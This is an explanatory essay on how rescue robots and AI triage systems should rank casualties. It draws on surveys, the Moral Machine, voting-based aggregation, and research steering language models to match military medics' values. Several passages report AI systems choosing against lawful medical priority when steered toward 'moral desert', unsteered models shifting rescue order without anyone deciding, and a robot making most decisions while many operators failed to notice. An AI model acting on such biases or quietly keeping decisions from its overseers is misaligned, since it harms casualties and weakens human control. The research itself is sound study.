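This score rises with every dog but never reaches 0.02, so no number of dogs could outweigh a 2% chance of saving a person. The ten dogs, with nine expected survivors, score about 0.009. They rank below the man with a 5% chance of survival but would rank above one with a 0.5% chance. The circular ranking also disappears, because each room gets a single score. B scores about 0.501, A 0.500 and C 0.498.

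Under this rule, the hundredth dog adds much less than the first, although it has just as much to lose. That is a drawback, but a smaller one than abandoning the farmer for his hens or searching an empty office while 200 dogs burn. Someone also has to choose the 0.02, since no philosophical theory supplies it. It would also be hard to know when a chance is that low. Among 300 people with a 1% chance each, only about three would survive if reached, and if robots never went to such people, nobody would find out whether the estimates were right.

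### What people choose in experiments

Adults usually put people before animals. This was one of the two strongest preferences in the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars. Smaller experiments show more about how firm the preference is and where it comes from.

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks and Caviola (2021) told 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults about two sinking boats carrying different numbers of people and of dogs or pigs. Participants could save only one boat, or say they couldn't decide.

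| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person over one dog | 35% | 85% |
| One dog over one person | 28% | 8% |
| One person over one pig | 57% | 93% |
| One pig over one person | 18% | 3% |

When choosing between one person and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the person. The paper's summary that "almost all" adults chose the person therefore overstates the result for dogs. The pattern held after excluding children who had saved ten plates instead of a person, so the children weren't just picking the bigger number. Participants in a smaller second study gave similar answers when asked what someone who always does the right thing would do.

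Even the 61% may not believe in strict priority. If they were adding up lives, we can infer only that they valued a dog's life at less than 1/100 of a person's. Someone who valued it at 1/150 would save the person from the boat and still send the robot to the ten dogs. To distinguish a low weight from strict priority, researchers would need to ask about thousands of dogs, or about a person with a small chance of survival.

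Children and adults gave similar ratings of the intelligence of humans, dogs and pigs, and of their capacity to suffer, so those beliefs don't explain the gap between the two age groups. Wilks and Caviola suspect that people learn adults' strong preference for humans from the society around them. Most of the children in the study, though, were white and lived in cities. In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues tested children and adults in the United States and Spain, using humans and monkeys of differing cognitive capacity to separate the effect of species from that of ability.

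In *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues had already tried to separate the effects of species and mental capacity in adults, in six studies with 2,217 participants. In one, mental capacity made some difference to people's choices, but species made more. The researchers asked 250 Americans who should get a single dose of medicine, a human or a chimpanzee, when both had a fatal disease. They described each as having higher or lower mental capacity and told participants that all could suffer equally. When the human had lower capacity and the chimpanzee higher, 66% chose the human, 14% chose the chimpanzee and 20% thought either choice was equally right. When the human had the higher capacity, 86% chose the human.

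Many participants in the later studies thought that all individuals, not only humans, should favour their own species. A robot has no species, so this view is an awkward basis for its rule. The robot could still favour people on behalf of the humans who sent it, but that rule would be based on loyalty, which has no bearing on whether a human life is worth more than a dog's.

People may also save an animal over a person out of loyalty. Topolski, Weaver and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing between the Emotional Dog and the Rational Pal*, asked 573 people whom they would save from an oncoming bus. When the choice was between a pet and a foreign tourist, 40.2% would save the pet if it was their own, and 12.6% if it was someone else's. About 2% would save their own pet over a grandparent or sibling. Among those who chose their pet over the tourist and explained why, about 60% mentioned their bond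 with it. The researchers recruited partly through a website for pet owners, so the figures may be higher than they would be for the general public. The 12.6% figure is more relevant to a fire service's robot, because any pet it rescues belongs to someone else.

Caviola (2020), working with Capraro, found that people asked to think emotionally favoured humans less, and favoured dogs over other animals more, than people asked to deliberate. Those who deliberated gave dogs, pigs, elephants and chimpanzees roughly equal status. A committee writing a rescue rule would therefore probably put people further ahead of animals than someone standing outside a burning kennel would, and might not rank a dog above a pig.

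Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, tested choices made at speed. They put 105 people in a virtual car with an obstacle in each lane, chosen from 17 people, animals, objects and groups, with an empty lane as a control. Drivers had either four seconds or one second to choose which to hit. The researchers then gave each obstacle a single value, v, and predicted choices from the difference:

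chance of sparing A rather than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B))

When drivers had four seconds to decide, the model predicted about 92% of their choices, and the dog had the highest value of any animal. When they had one second, the model's accuracy fell to 81%, and drivers hit an obstacle 12% of the time when the other lane was empty, up from 2.8%. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that an algorithm may be preferable when time is very short.

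Their values can't be used as weights in a rescue rule, though. A gap of 3 between a person and an animal would mean that drivers spared the person about 95% of the time, not that the person was worth any particular number of animals. The researchers also removed three participants who went against the model's predictions in more than half their trials, which could exclude someone who consistently put animals first. They ask whether a car should take a 5% risk of injuring a person to avoid almost certainly killing a dog, but their experiment didn't include such a choice.

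### Rescuing animals for people's sake

Saving an animal can also save people. Some owners run back into burning houses for their pets, and others refuse to leave without them. Some residents stayed behind with their animals during Hurricane Katrina. After the storm, in 2006, the US Congress passed a law requiring state and local disaster plans to account for household pets and service animals.

An expected-lives rule can count the risk that an owner will die going back for a pet, without giving the animal itself any weight. Suppose an owner has a 20% chance of going back in for her dog, and a 5% chance of dying if she does. Fetching the dog then saves 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 human lives on average, so even under strict priority the robot should go to the dog before a person it has a 0.5% chance of saving. But the owner has to know that the robot is on its way, or she may still go in. If a firefighter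 can hold her back at the door, the dog's score falls to zero.

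## Should the ranking follow public opinion?

Philosophical argument leaves some numbers open, such as how much extra weight a child should get and where to cap the weight of animals. One way to set them is to ask the public. Residents pay for the fire service and are subject to its rule, and ethicists disagree too much to settle the numbers themselves.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such opinions comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a car's brakes had failed, and the visitor chose which of two groups of one to five characters it would kill. Visitors could not answer that both outcomes were equally bad.

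The researchers measured each preference by how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other. For age the difference was 0.49, so roughly three in four choices between younger and older characters favoured the younger. The preferences for younger characters, for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were the three strongest. The preference for a child over an ordinary adult was milder, with visitors 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult.

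Countries fell into three clusters. Respondents from the "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, favoured the young much less than others did. Those from the "Southern" cluster, mainly Latin America and places with French influence, favoured the young more and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. A manufacturer that followed local opinion would therefore need different weights for the same robot in Tokyo and Bogotá.

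People visited the Moral Machine website because it went viral, and they were not selected to represent their countries. Awad and colleagues think the visitors resemble internet users with an interest in driverless cars. Millions of answers make the random error tiny but don't correct for the people missing from the sample. The researchers warn policymakers not to treat the results as decisive.

### From cars to rescue

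In the Moral Machine, visitors know who each character is and who will die under each choice. A rescue robot has to choose without that certainty, for example between someone who is probably a child, with a 0.4 chance of surviving, and someone who is probably an adult, with a 0.9 chance. The site's answers don't show how visitors would make that trade-off.

The car also kills the people it hits, whereas a robot that goes to one room fails to save the people in the other. Someone might object to a car targeting the old and still want a robot to rescue the young first. Visitors showed only a weak preference for letting the car stay on course, so the public may care less than philosophers do about the difference between acting and not acting.

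Forced choices can also produce an apparent public preference that most people don't have. Suppose 80% of visitors think an executive and a homeless person matter equally and click at random, while 20% always spare the executive. The executive is then spared in 60% of the choices.

### Surveys about triage

Keßler and Krumpal (2025), in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, studied a choice closer to the one the robot faces. In August 2023 they asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe which of two patients should get the only ventilator, varying the patients' ages and chances of survival. A patient with an 80% chance of survival was 29.9 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one with a 20% chance. A 75-year-old was 28.3 percentage points less likely to be chosen than a 25-year-old.

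If these effects are additive, respondents would split almost evenly between saving a 25-year-old with a 20% chance of survival and a 75-year-old with an 80% chance. That implies they give saving the younger patient about four times the weight of saving the older one, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Over 100 such choices, always picking the younger patient would save about 20 people, while always picking the older one would save about 80. Counting life-years could justify a weight that high, but anyone who wants to use age only as a tiebreaker would have to overrule the public here.

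Respondents gave smaller advantages to parents (9.4 points), vaccinated people (7.7) and volunteers (3.8). Disability made no clear difference. The profiles didn't mention income or occupation, so the results can't show whether people would favour the rich.

Respondents also rated whole procedures for fairness from 1 to 6. Treating the patients most likely to survive first scored 5.0 and treating the sickest first scored 4.2, although the two often lead to different choices. A lottery came last, at 2.4. When Keßler and Krumpal offered a lottery as a third option in individual cases, people chose it 20.3% of the time, so forcing a choice conceals a fair amount of indifference or reluctance.

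Lotteries are unpopular elsewhere too. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,380 people in 14 countries about how to share 500 COVID-19 vaccines among 1,000 nurses. Average agreement was 37 out of 100 for a lottery and 61 for a committee of doctors, and the committee scored higher in every country. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which most Dutch students called two patients equally deserving, yet only 17% tossed a coin between them. People seem to want a reason for choosing even when they admit there isn't one. The students' reluctance is weak evidence against tossing a coin between two casualties with identical prospects, because they gave no better reason for their choice.

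All of this concerns hospitals. Keßler and Krumpal call for repeating their study with triage at the scene of a disaster, where a robot would work.

### Public forums

Surveys take minutes, while public forums give people time to learn and argue. In Maryland, 324 members of the public and health professionals joined 15 discussions about scarce ventilators, described by Biddison, Gwon and Schoch-Spana (2018), in *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*. Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, repeated the exercise with 30 people in Central Texas. Over about seven hours, participants heard from experts, debated six principles in small groups, questioned a panel and then discussed whether doctors may take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Afterwards they recorded how often each principle should guide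 decisions:

| Principle | Texas: often or always | Maryland: often or always |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the current illness | 87% | 71% |
| Likely to live longest | 50% | 56% |
| Value to others in the pandemic | 40% | 48% |
| Fewest life stages lived | 33% | 30% |
| First come, first served | 27% | 21% |
| Lottery | 10% | 4% |

As in the surveys, participants ranked likelihood of survival first and a lottery last. One Texan compared the lottery to playing bingo with her life. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* reports that an online forum of 47 people from Quebec and Ontario also favored the patients most likely to survive. This agreement across formats and places is the firmest finding in the literature, and it supports ranking by expected lives saved.

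Opinion on age is less settled. Only about a third of forum participants would often use "fewest life stages", but "youngest first" was the second most popular procedure in the ventilator survey. Discussion may have made people more cautious, but the wording also differed, since the survey defined "youngest first" by years left to live, which is closer to the forums' "live longest".

The survey and the forums differed most on taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another. In the survey, people's choices didn't depend on whether a patient was already on the ventilator. In the forums, reallocation caused some of the hardest arguments, and more than a third of participants in each state rejected it or were unsure about it. A robot that leaves a casualty partway through a rescue to help another would raise the same issue, but a designer who had read only the survey wouldn't expect people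 to object.

### Averaging the voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million people into a program that could choose for a car. It works in four steps:

1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
2. Software learns a model of that voter's preferences.
3. It averages all the models into one.
4. In a dilemma, the car takes the outcome that scores highest in the averaged model.

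Each outcome x is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs would die. A voter's model gives each number a weight, β, and adds up the results:

u(x) = β1x1 + β2x2 + … + β23x23

chance of preferring x to z = Φ(u(x) − u(z))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a gap of 0 into a 50% chance and a gap of 1 into 84%. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in this model, the top-scoring outcome wins or ties for first under all the common voting rules, so the designer doesn't have to pick one.

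With two outcomes, the averaged model matched a simulated election among the individual models 98.2% of the time. This tests only the averaging, not how well each model represents its voter. The real voters gave about 14 answers each, fewer than the 23 weights in each model. In simulations with 20 weights, a group's learned models picked the right winner from five outcomes only 74.6% of the time, even with 30 answers per voter. Later work improved predictions by sharing information across the models.

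A smaller, better-informed electorate may work better. Some of the same researchers built a system for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, with a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff as voters. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models built from their answers predicted about 90% of their choices. A fire service could do the same with crews, medics and residents.

### Weights for breaking ties

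In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Software searches for the plan with the most transplants, and several plans often tie. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used public opinion to break the ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

They first asked 100 people which features of patients ought to count, and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problems. The researchers gave each type of patient a score, p, that best fitted the answers:

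chance of choosing i over j = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The young, healthy, light drinker scored 1, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer scored about 0.0028. Like the scores from the virtual-driving experiment, these measure only how reliably people choose one patient over the other, so they don't show that one patient of the first type is worth about 360 of the second. Noothigattu and colleagues consider the use of such scores as weights the study's main limitation. Freedman and colleagues never let the scores reduce the number of transplants in a plan, because nobody had compared groups of different sizes.

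In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, the highest-ranked type of patient found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked type. Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order gave almost the same results, so their size hardly mattered. The scores mostly affected patients whose blood types made them hard to match.

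### When the majority is unjust

Moral Machine visitors also favoured executives over homeless people. This preference for higher status was clear, though weaker than the one for age, and it was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. A rule that followed public opinion there would give poor people, who are already disadvantaged, lower priority in a fire.

Averaging makes this worse. In the example where 80% of visitors are indifferent between an executive and a homeless person, the averaged model gives the executive a slightly higher score. The robot then picks the executive every time the two are otherwise equal, so the prejudice of one visitor in five decides every such case. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out, which is true of random errors but not of a shared bias.

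The best reason to consult people is that they might agree to a rule before knowing whom it will favour. But a website visitor who chooses to spare an executive over a homeless person already knows that he isn't homeless, and probably few of the visitors were. His choice therefore isn't the kind of consent that justifies a rule.

Minorities among the voters lose out as well. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, imagine two groups, each with its own list of weights, and treat the lists as arrows separated by an angle θ. Identical preferences have an angle of 0° and opposite ones 180°. If the minority's share of the population is α, their geometry implies:

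share of disputes the minority wins = φ/θ, where tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

A 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes when the two groups' preferences are 90° apart, but only about 13% when they are 150° apart. If both groups strategically exaggerate their answers, the majority wins every dispute whenever their answers reach a stable outcome.

One remedy is to pick a voter at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences, which gives each group a share of the decisions proportional to its size. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules with a similar aim on models of Moral Machine voters from different countries. These methods are fairer to voters but don't protect casualties from voters' prejudices. If 20% of voters despise homeless people, a proportional rule guarantees that those voters' preferences will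 decide some rescues.

### Barring some criteria first

A fire service could rule out status, sex and race as criteria before consulting anyone, so that no majority could reinstate them. Noothigattu and colleagues' design allows for this. It uses voting only when legal constraints haven't settled the matter, and they hope to add ethical principles over time.

The list of barred criteria can't come from a poll. In Freedman's first survey, nine people wanted a patient's criminal record to count and four didn't, while seven wanted "societal contribution" to count and three didn't. Both criteria dropped out only because few people had mentioned them. The list has to come from law or from an argument about equal treatment, as when Germany's constitutional court ruled out long-term survival as a criterion.

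A permitted criterion can also act as a proxy for a barred one. A participant in Texas feared that "value to others" would soon cover rich people who could help pay for the recovery. Ranking people by their chance of survival can similarly disadvantage the poor, because poverty damages health. But ignoring survival chances would lead to more deaths, so a service should keep using them and check whether the estimates are accurate for poorer residents.

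### Leaving only the ties to opinion

Using public opinion only as a tie-breaker doesn't reduce the expected number of lives saved in any one choice, but its influence depends on how often the rule produces ties. A rule that scores expected lives to three decimal places almost never does. START sorts patients into only four colours, so ties are common, and after a bad fire the tie-breaker could decide which of the people tagged red wait for an ambulance.

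Tie-breakers can matter a great deal to patients. In the kidney simulations, the total number of transplants barely changed, but one type of patient did far better than another. A tie-breaker based on status would be just as unjust as giving status weight in the ranking, though it would lead to fewer deaths. Using public opinion only to break ties therefore usefully limits the damage, but it works only after the service has barred the unjust criteria.

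### Deliberation instead of polls

Forum participants noticed injustices that a click can't record. Texans pointed out that first come, first served would favour neighbourhoods with more hospitals, and people in both states worried that patients would lie about their medical histories. Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog sought similar detail in *Understanding citizens’ preferences for prioritising patients* (2026) by interviewing citizens in the Netherlands, who thought aloud about who should get scarce surgery first.

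Forums have their own biases. In Texas, 70% of participants had a college degree, and the organisers chose the six principles and the experts. Discussion also doesn't always produce an answer that a programmer could turn into a weight. *Priority setting of ICU resources in an influenza pandemic* quotes a participant in a Canadian town hall who began with clear views and ended up "completely confused", which may be a reasonable response to the problem.

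A forum would probably do better discussing outcomes than weights. Few people have a view on whether a child should have a weight of 1.5, but they could debate how many extra deaths they would accept over 100 fires to save more children.

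## Should a machine copy a medic's values or hand the choice back?

An army or a fire service could also base a machine's values on those of the medics who would otherwise make the decisions. In the Moment, a US military research programme, has been testing this approach. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), which announced the programme, notes that experienced people often disagree about hard cases. One medic will leave a stable patient to look for more casualties, while another will stay. The programme's researchers treat each such tendency as a decision-maker attribute, which they can measure in a person and try to reproduce in a machine.

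The procedure has five steps:

1. A medic answers a series of triage scenarios, each designed to bring out one attribute.
2. Software turns the answers into a profile.
3. Researchers steer an AI system, usually a language model, towards that profile.
4. They score how closely the system's choices match the medic's.
5. The medic reviews the choices of several unnamed decision-makers, rates how far to trust each one, and says which of them should make such decisions in future.

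Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, explain how one team handled the profile and the score. A medic who generally tries to save the most people will sometimes choose differently, so the team recorded each attribute as a probability distribution instead of a single number. To compare a medic's distribution, P, with a system's, Q, they used a standard measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

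divergence = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a set of choices is. With entropy in bits, the divergence ranges from 0 when the two distributions are identical to 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose a medic picks the option that saves more people in eight scenarios out of ten. A system that picks it in six has a divergence of about 0.03 from the medic, and one that picks it in two has a divergence of 0.28.

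In this simplified version, a system matches the medic perfectly if they each pick the option in eight of the ten scenarios. They could still disagree in four scenarios if the system's two exceptions differ from the medic's. A good score therefore shows a similar overall pattern, but not agreement about each patient. The profiles are also rough. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate one needs 30 to 50 questions, but their experiments used about 12 for each attribute and later only six.

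### Steering a language model

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) published the programme's first public dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes, and labelled the possible answers "high" or "low" on the relevant attribute.

| Attribute | What a "high" decision-maker does | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when an exception looks sensible | 3 |
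| Fairness | Treats people alike, whatever their group, status or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers a predictable result, even if it is somewhat worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Stays with the current patient instead of switching to a new one | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favours patients who behaved well or weren't to blame | 12 |
| Utilitarianism | Tries to save the most people | 21 |

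Hu and colleagues steered the models without retraining them. The instructions before each scenario described the attribute and how a decision-maker high or low in it would act. To get a "high fairness" decision, they ran the scenario five times with the high description and five times with the low one, counted each answer as a vote for a patient, and subtracted each patient's low votes from their high votes. Suppose patient A gets two votes with the high description and none with the low one, while patient B gets three with the high description and five with the low one. A scores 2 and B scores −2, so the system treats A, even though B got more votes with the high description. The subtraction corrects for a model's tendency to choose B whatever its instructions.

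The best of the four models, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, matched the target about half the time when unsteered. With the instructions, it matched 80% of the "high" targets and 76% of the "low" ones. With voting, those figures were 83% and 86%. Another model, Falcon, fell from 61% to 47% on "high" targets.

Those models are long out of date, but steering remained imperfect with newer ones. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) ran the same scenarios on four later models, which scored between 66% and 75% with instructions alone. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, did no better than one with 7 billion. A specialised model that rates how far each value supports an option reached 83%, but it scored 50% on fairness, the same as a system that ignored its target would.

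Kitware, the company behind both of these studies, describes a later design of its own in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). A language model scores each option on each attribute, and a separate statistical step makes the recommendation. Kitware has made its tools public, so others can inspect this step.

### Do medics trust a system that chooses as they do?

Cohn and colleagues measured how much priority people gave to saving the most lives, and how much they favoured patients likely to recover good function. In an early trial with 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics, a closer match on either attribute didn't predict more trust. The team then made the scenarios clearer by adding a severity score for each patient. In the next study, a closer match on saving the most lives predicted trust, but a closer match on quality of recovery didn't.

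The team then devised a new way to measure the attributes and reanalyzed the data from the same study. This time the match predicted trust for both. Because they developed the method after seeing the disappointing result, the reanalysis is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be.

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report a larger experiment with 64 military medical staff from the Virginia Air National Guard and an army division in Hawaii, most of them combat medics. It used four attributes:

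- merit focus, or how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
- affiliation focus, or how far a medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit
- personal safety, or how far a medic puts their own safety first when there is danger
- search or stay, or how readily a medic leaves current patients to look for others.

The correlation between match and trust was 0.22 when the systems copied one attribute and 0.23 when they copied several, so the match explained about 5% of the variation in trust in each case. The attributes did predict behaviour outside the questionnaire, including the order in which participants treated and evacuated patients in virtual reality.

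Participants also had to choose between a system matched to them and an unsteered one, and picked the matched system 85% of the time. This is a much stronger result than the correlation, but both options were machines, so it doesn't show how many medics would rather have kept the decision themselves. Kitware reports that DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions in the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first. Picking one machine over another 85% of the time doesn't meet that target, and the second phase concerns cybersecurity, not triage.

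Britain ran its own trial in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Participants worked through mass casualty scenarios on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement by Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. They then reviewed the responses of a "medic" and decided whether they would delegate to that person. The researchers revealed only after the exercise that the medic was an AI system that either matched or clashed with the participant's own attributes, which included merit, affiliation, and quantity and quality of life. The announcement gave no results.

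Hiding the AI lets the researchers measure the effect of the choices without people's feelings about machines influencing their answers. But medics using such a system in the field would know it was an AI, which could raise or lower their trust. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which people preferred humans to make life-and-death decisions, and another in which people delegated more readily to AI because it has no motives of its own.

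### What trust leaves out

Smith and colleagues also tested 263 civilians with no medical training. Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving an AI system a higher trust rating when it made the same triage choice they did. If 40% of people would give a high rating to a system that disagreed with them, about 55% would give one to a system that agreed. Explanations raised trust most among people who agreed with the system, so they seem to have done more to reassure people than to change their minds.

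These participants knew no more about triage than other members of the public, but agreement still raised their trust. A medic with a bad habit would probably also trust a system that shared it. Suppose a medic can treat only one of two people, and he chooses a soldier from his own unit, whose chance of survival would rise by 0.5, over a stranger, whose chance would rise by 0.7. His choice lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.2. A system that copied him would make the same choice, and he might give it his highest rating. But it would be useless as a check on him, because it would also put the soldier first.

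Copying also spreads the habit beyond one medic. Dstl hopes that one experienced medic's principles could guide others, so that they can treat larger groups more quickly. Over 500 such choices, a system copied from this medic would lose about 100 people who would have survived if it had always treated whoever would gain most.

Choosing between written options also doesn't test how well a system reads injuries. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that the decision to delegate should depend on an agent's accuracy and available actions as well as its values. Suppose a system that shares the medic's values misreads injuries in 30 cases out of 100, and so makes choices the medic would reject. A second system misreads them in five, but its different values lead to choices the medic would reject in another ten. The medic would accept 85 of the second system's choices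 and 70 of the first's. Robots that misjudge severe bleeding as often as Carnegie Mellon's did would probably gain more from better sensors than from values closer to the medic's.

A medic and a system may also make the same choice for different reasons. The medic may treat a bleeding soldier first because they are friends, while the system does so because of the bleeding. They will choose differently when the friend is the less badly hurt of two patients. *Position*, a paper written for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that AI for high-stakes decisions should reason much as its users do and report that reasoning faithfully. In Cohn's experiments, participants saw only the decisions.

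### The Geneva Convention's medical rule

Two of the four attributes in McVay's experiment, a patient's unit and blame for the fight, seem to conflict with the law of war. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded and sick members of armed forces. It prohibits adverse distinctions based on nationality, race, sex, religion, political opinions or similar criteria, and permits priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons. Neither attribute is a medical reason, and the article protects a wounded enemy even if he started the shooting.

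In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a car injures a thief and a person who tried to stop him, and the thief's injuries are worse. An unsteered language model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When the researchers set the same model to high moral desert, it treated the other person first, on the ground that he had more "moral merit". The Convention wouldn't cover this civilian case, but in a war the same setting would replace a lawful reason for choosing who is treated first with an unlawful one.

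The conflict is less clear when medical need is equal. Dstl describes all the injuries in its affiliation question as comparable, so urgent medical reasons can't determine who goes first. Article 12 doesn't prescribe a tie-breaker. A medic who always chose his own side would still risk breaking the ban on adverse distinctions, but one who tossed a coin would not. McVay's definition of affiliation focus isn't limited to ties.

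DARPA defends the programme by arguing that trusted experts disagree about the right answers in difficult triage, whereas ordinary tests of AI compare its output with known correct answers. Matt Turek, who ran the programme when it began, also argued that "one-size-fits-all risk values" would fail in combat, because situations and commanders' intentions change quickly. He modelled the approach on medical imaging, where radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places and researchers accept a computer's line if it falls within the range of the experts' lines.

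The comparison works less well for values. An organ has a real edge, and experts' outlines scatter around it, so a line within their range is unlikely to be far wrong. But medics' values may include some that the law forbids. If one medic in ten puts his own unit first, a machine that does so falls within the human range, but a wounded stranger has the same complaint against it as against the medic.

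Turek's argument is much stronger for search or stay. Good medics disagree about when to leave a patient and look for others, the answer depends on the mission, and either choice can be made for medical reasons. Reasonable medics also differ on personal safety, but copying that attribute into a robot makes little sense. A drone with a cautious medic's profile would keep away from a burning room even though no medic would be at risk. The attribute is useful only when the system advises people who would have to go in.

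Researchers could still use the programme's methods to measure how merit and affiliation influence a medic's choices, without letting a system act on either factor. A commander might want to know that a medic tends to favour his own unit, and could use the measurement in training to help remove that bias.

### What language models choose when nobody sets their values

Leaving a language model unsteered doesn't make it neutral. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) revised Hu's scenarios and expanded the set to 200. When asked for an immediate decision, GPT-4 matched 85.5% of the "high" targets and 14.5% of the "low" ones. Those figures add up to 100%, as they would if it gave the same answers whichever target the researchers set. GPT-4o's results were similar, at 88% and 22%.

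These models therefore leaned heavily towards answers labelled "high", whereas the unsteered models in Hu's study gave them only 49% to 61% of the time. Some of the difference may come from the revised scenarios. If the rest comes from the models, a fire service that replaced one language model with another could change its order of rescue without anyone deciding to.

The pooled figures don't show which values the models favoured, because "high" covers both treating everyone alike and rewarding the deserving. It also covers both staying with the current patient and saving the most people, and these two aims can conflict in a mass casualty incident.

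Chen and colleagues reduced the lean by having the model list the relevant facts about each option, give each fact a weight, drop those with very low weights and add up the rest. With this method, GPT-4o matched 68% of the "low" targets, up from 22%, and about 90% of the "high" ones. GPT-4 also improved on "low" targets, but its match rate on "high" ones fell from 85.5% to about 78%.

Accuracy on these attributes can't show how a model trades lives off by age, nationality or species. A service could test this by asking the model to choose between two casualties who have the same injuries and chance of survival but differ in one detail, such as being aged 30 or 70. It should run each pair in both orders, in case the model favours whoever comes first in the text. It could then add people to one side until the choice flips. If a model saves one 30-year-old over three 70-year-olds but not over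 four, it is treating the younger life as worth between three and four of the older ones. The service would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

### Handing the sensitive choices to a person

Another approach is for the machine to recognise when a decision needs human values and hand it to a person. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) describe such a design in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*. A robot estimates how morally sensitive each decision is, makes the less sensitive ones itself and passes the others to a human operator, who can also take over any decision at any time. The robot explains why it kept or passed on each decision.

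The 2024 paper reports a discussion among five experts about how to measure "meaningful human control", which roughly means that someone understands what a robot may do, can change it and can answer for the result. It doesn't include a test of the design. The experts thought the most telling errors were "misses", in which the robot wrongly treats a sensitive decision as routine and the operator doesn't step in. If a robot wrongly keeps 20 sensitive decisions and the operator takes back 12, the hit rate is 60%. All five agreed that misses caused by operator overload show a lack of control, even if the operator had the authority to intervene.

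The experiment came a year later. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 people, recruited through their university and personal contacts, supervise simulated firefighting robots in a building with 14 offices. They based the tasks on how the Rotterdam fire brigade works with its own robot. To predict moral sensitivity, they consulted firefighters and then asked 54 people to rate various situations. For the decision to send a firefighter in to rescue a critically injured victim, they arrived at:

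M = 6.47 − 0.05R − 1.91C − 0.48N

M is the predicted sensitivity, on a scale from 0 to 6, and R is the number of minutes before the building may collapse. C is 1 if the temperature is below the safety limit and 0 if it is above. N is 1 if the victim is near the source of the fire and 0 if not.

Survey respondents became uncomfortable with a machine deciding once M passed about 4.2. The researchers built one robot that handed decisions to the operator when M was above 3.5 and another that did so only above 5. If the building has 30 minutes left, the temperature is above the limit and the victim is far from the fire, M is 4.97, so the first robot asks the operator whether to risk a firefighter's life and the second decides for itself. With 20 minutes left, M is 5.47 and both robots ask.

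Each participant worked with both robots. The first handed about 71% of decisions to the participant, and the second about 19%. Participants gave the first robot a higher average rating for moral trust, 5.8 against 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 7, but rated the two about equally for competence. They also had more meaningful control over the first, as measured by a score that combined questionnaires with tests of what they knew and did. When a robot described the possible consequences of each option, people took more decisions back, especially the sensitive ones. Describing how each factor had affected the sensitivity score had no such clear effect.

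One robot handed over 71% of decisions and the other 19%, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference. Of those 38, 22 preferred the robot that asked more often and 11 preferred the other. An operator could therefore supervise a robot without realising that it makes four-fifths of the decisions.

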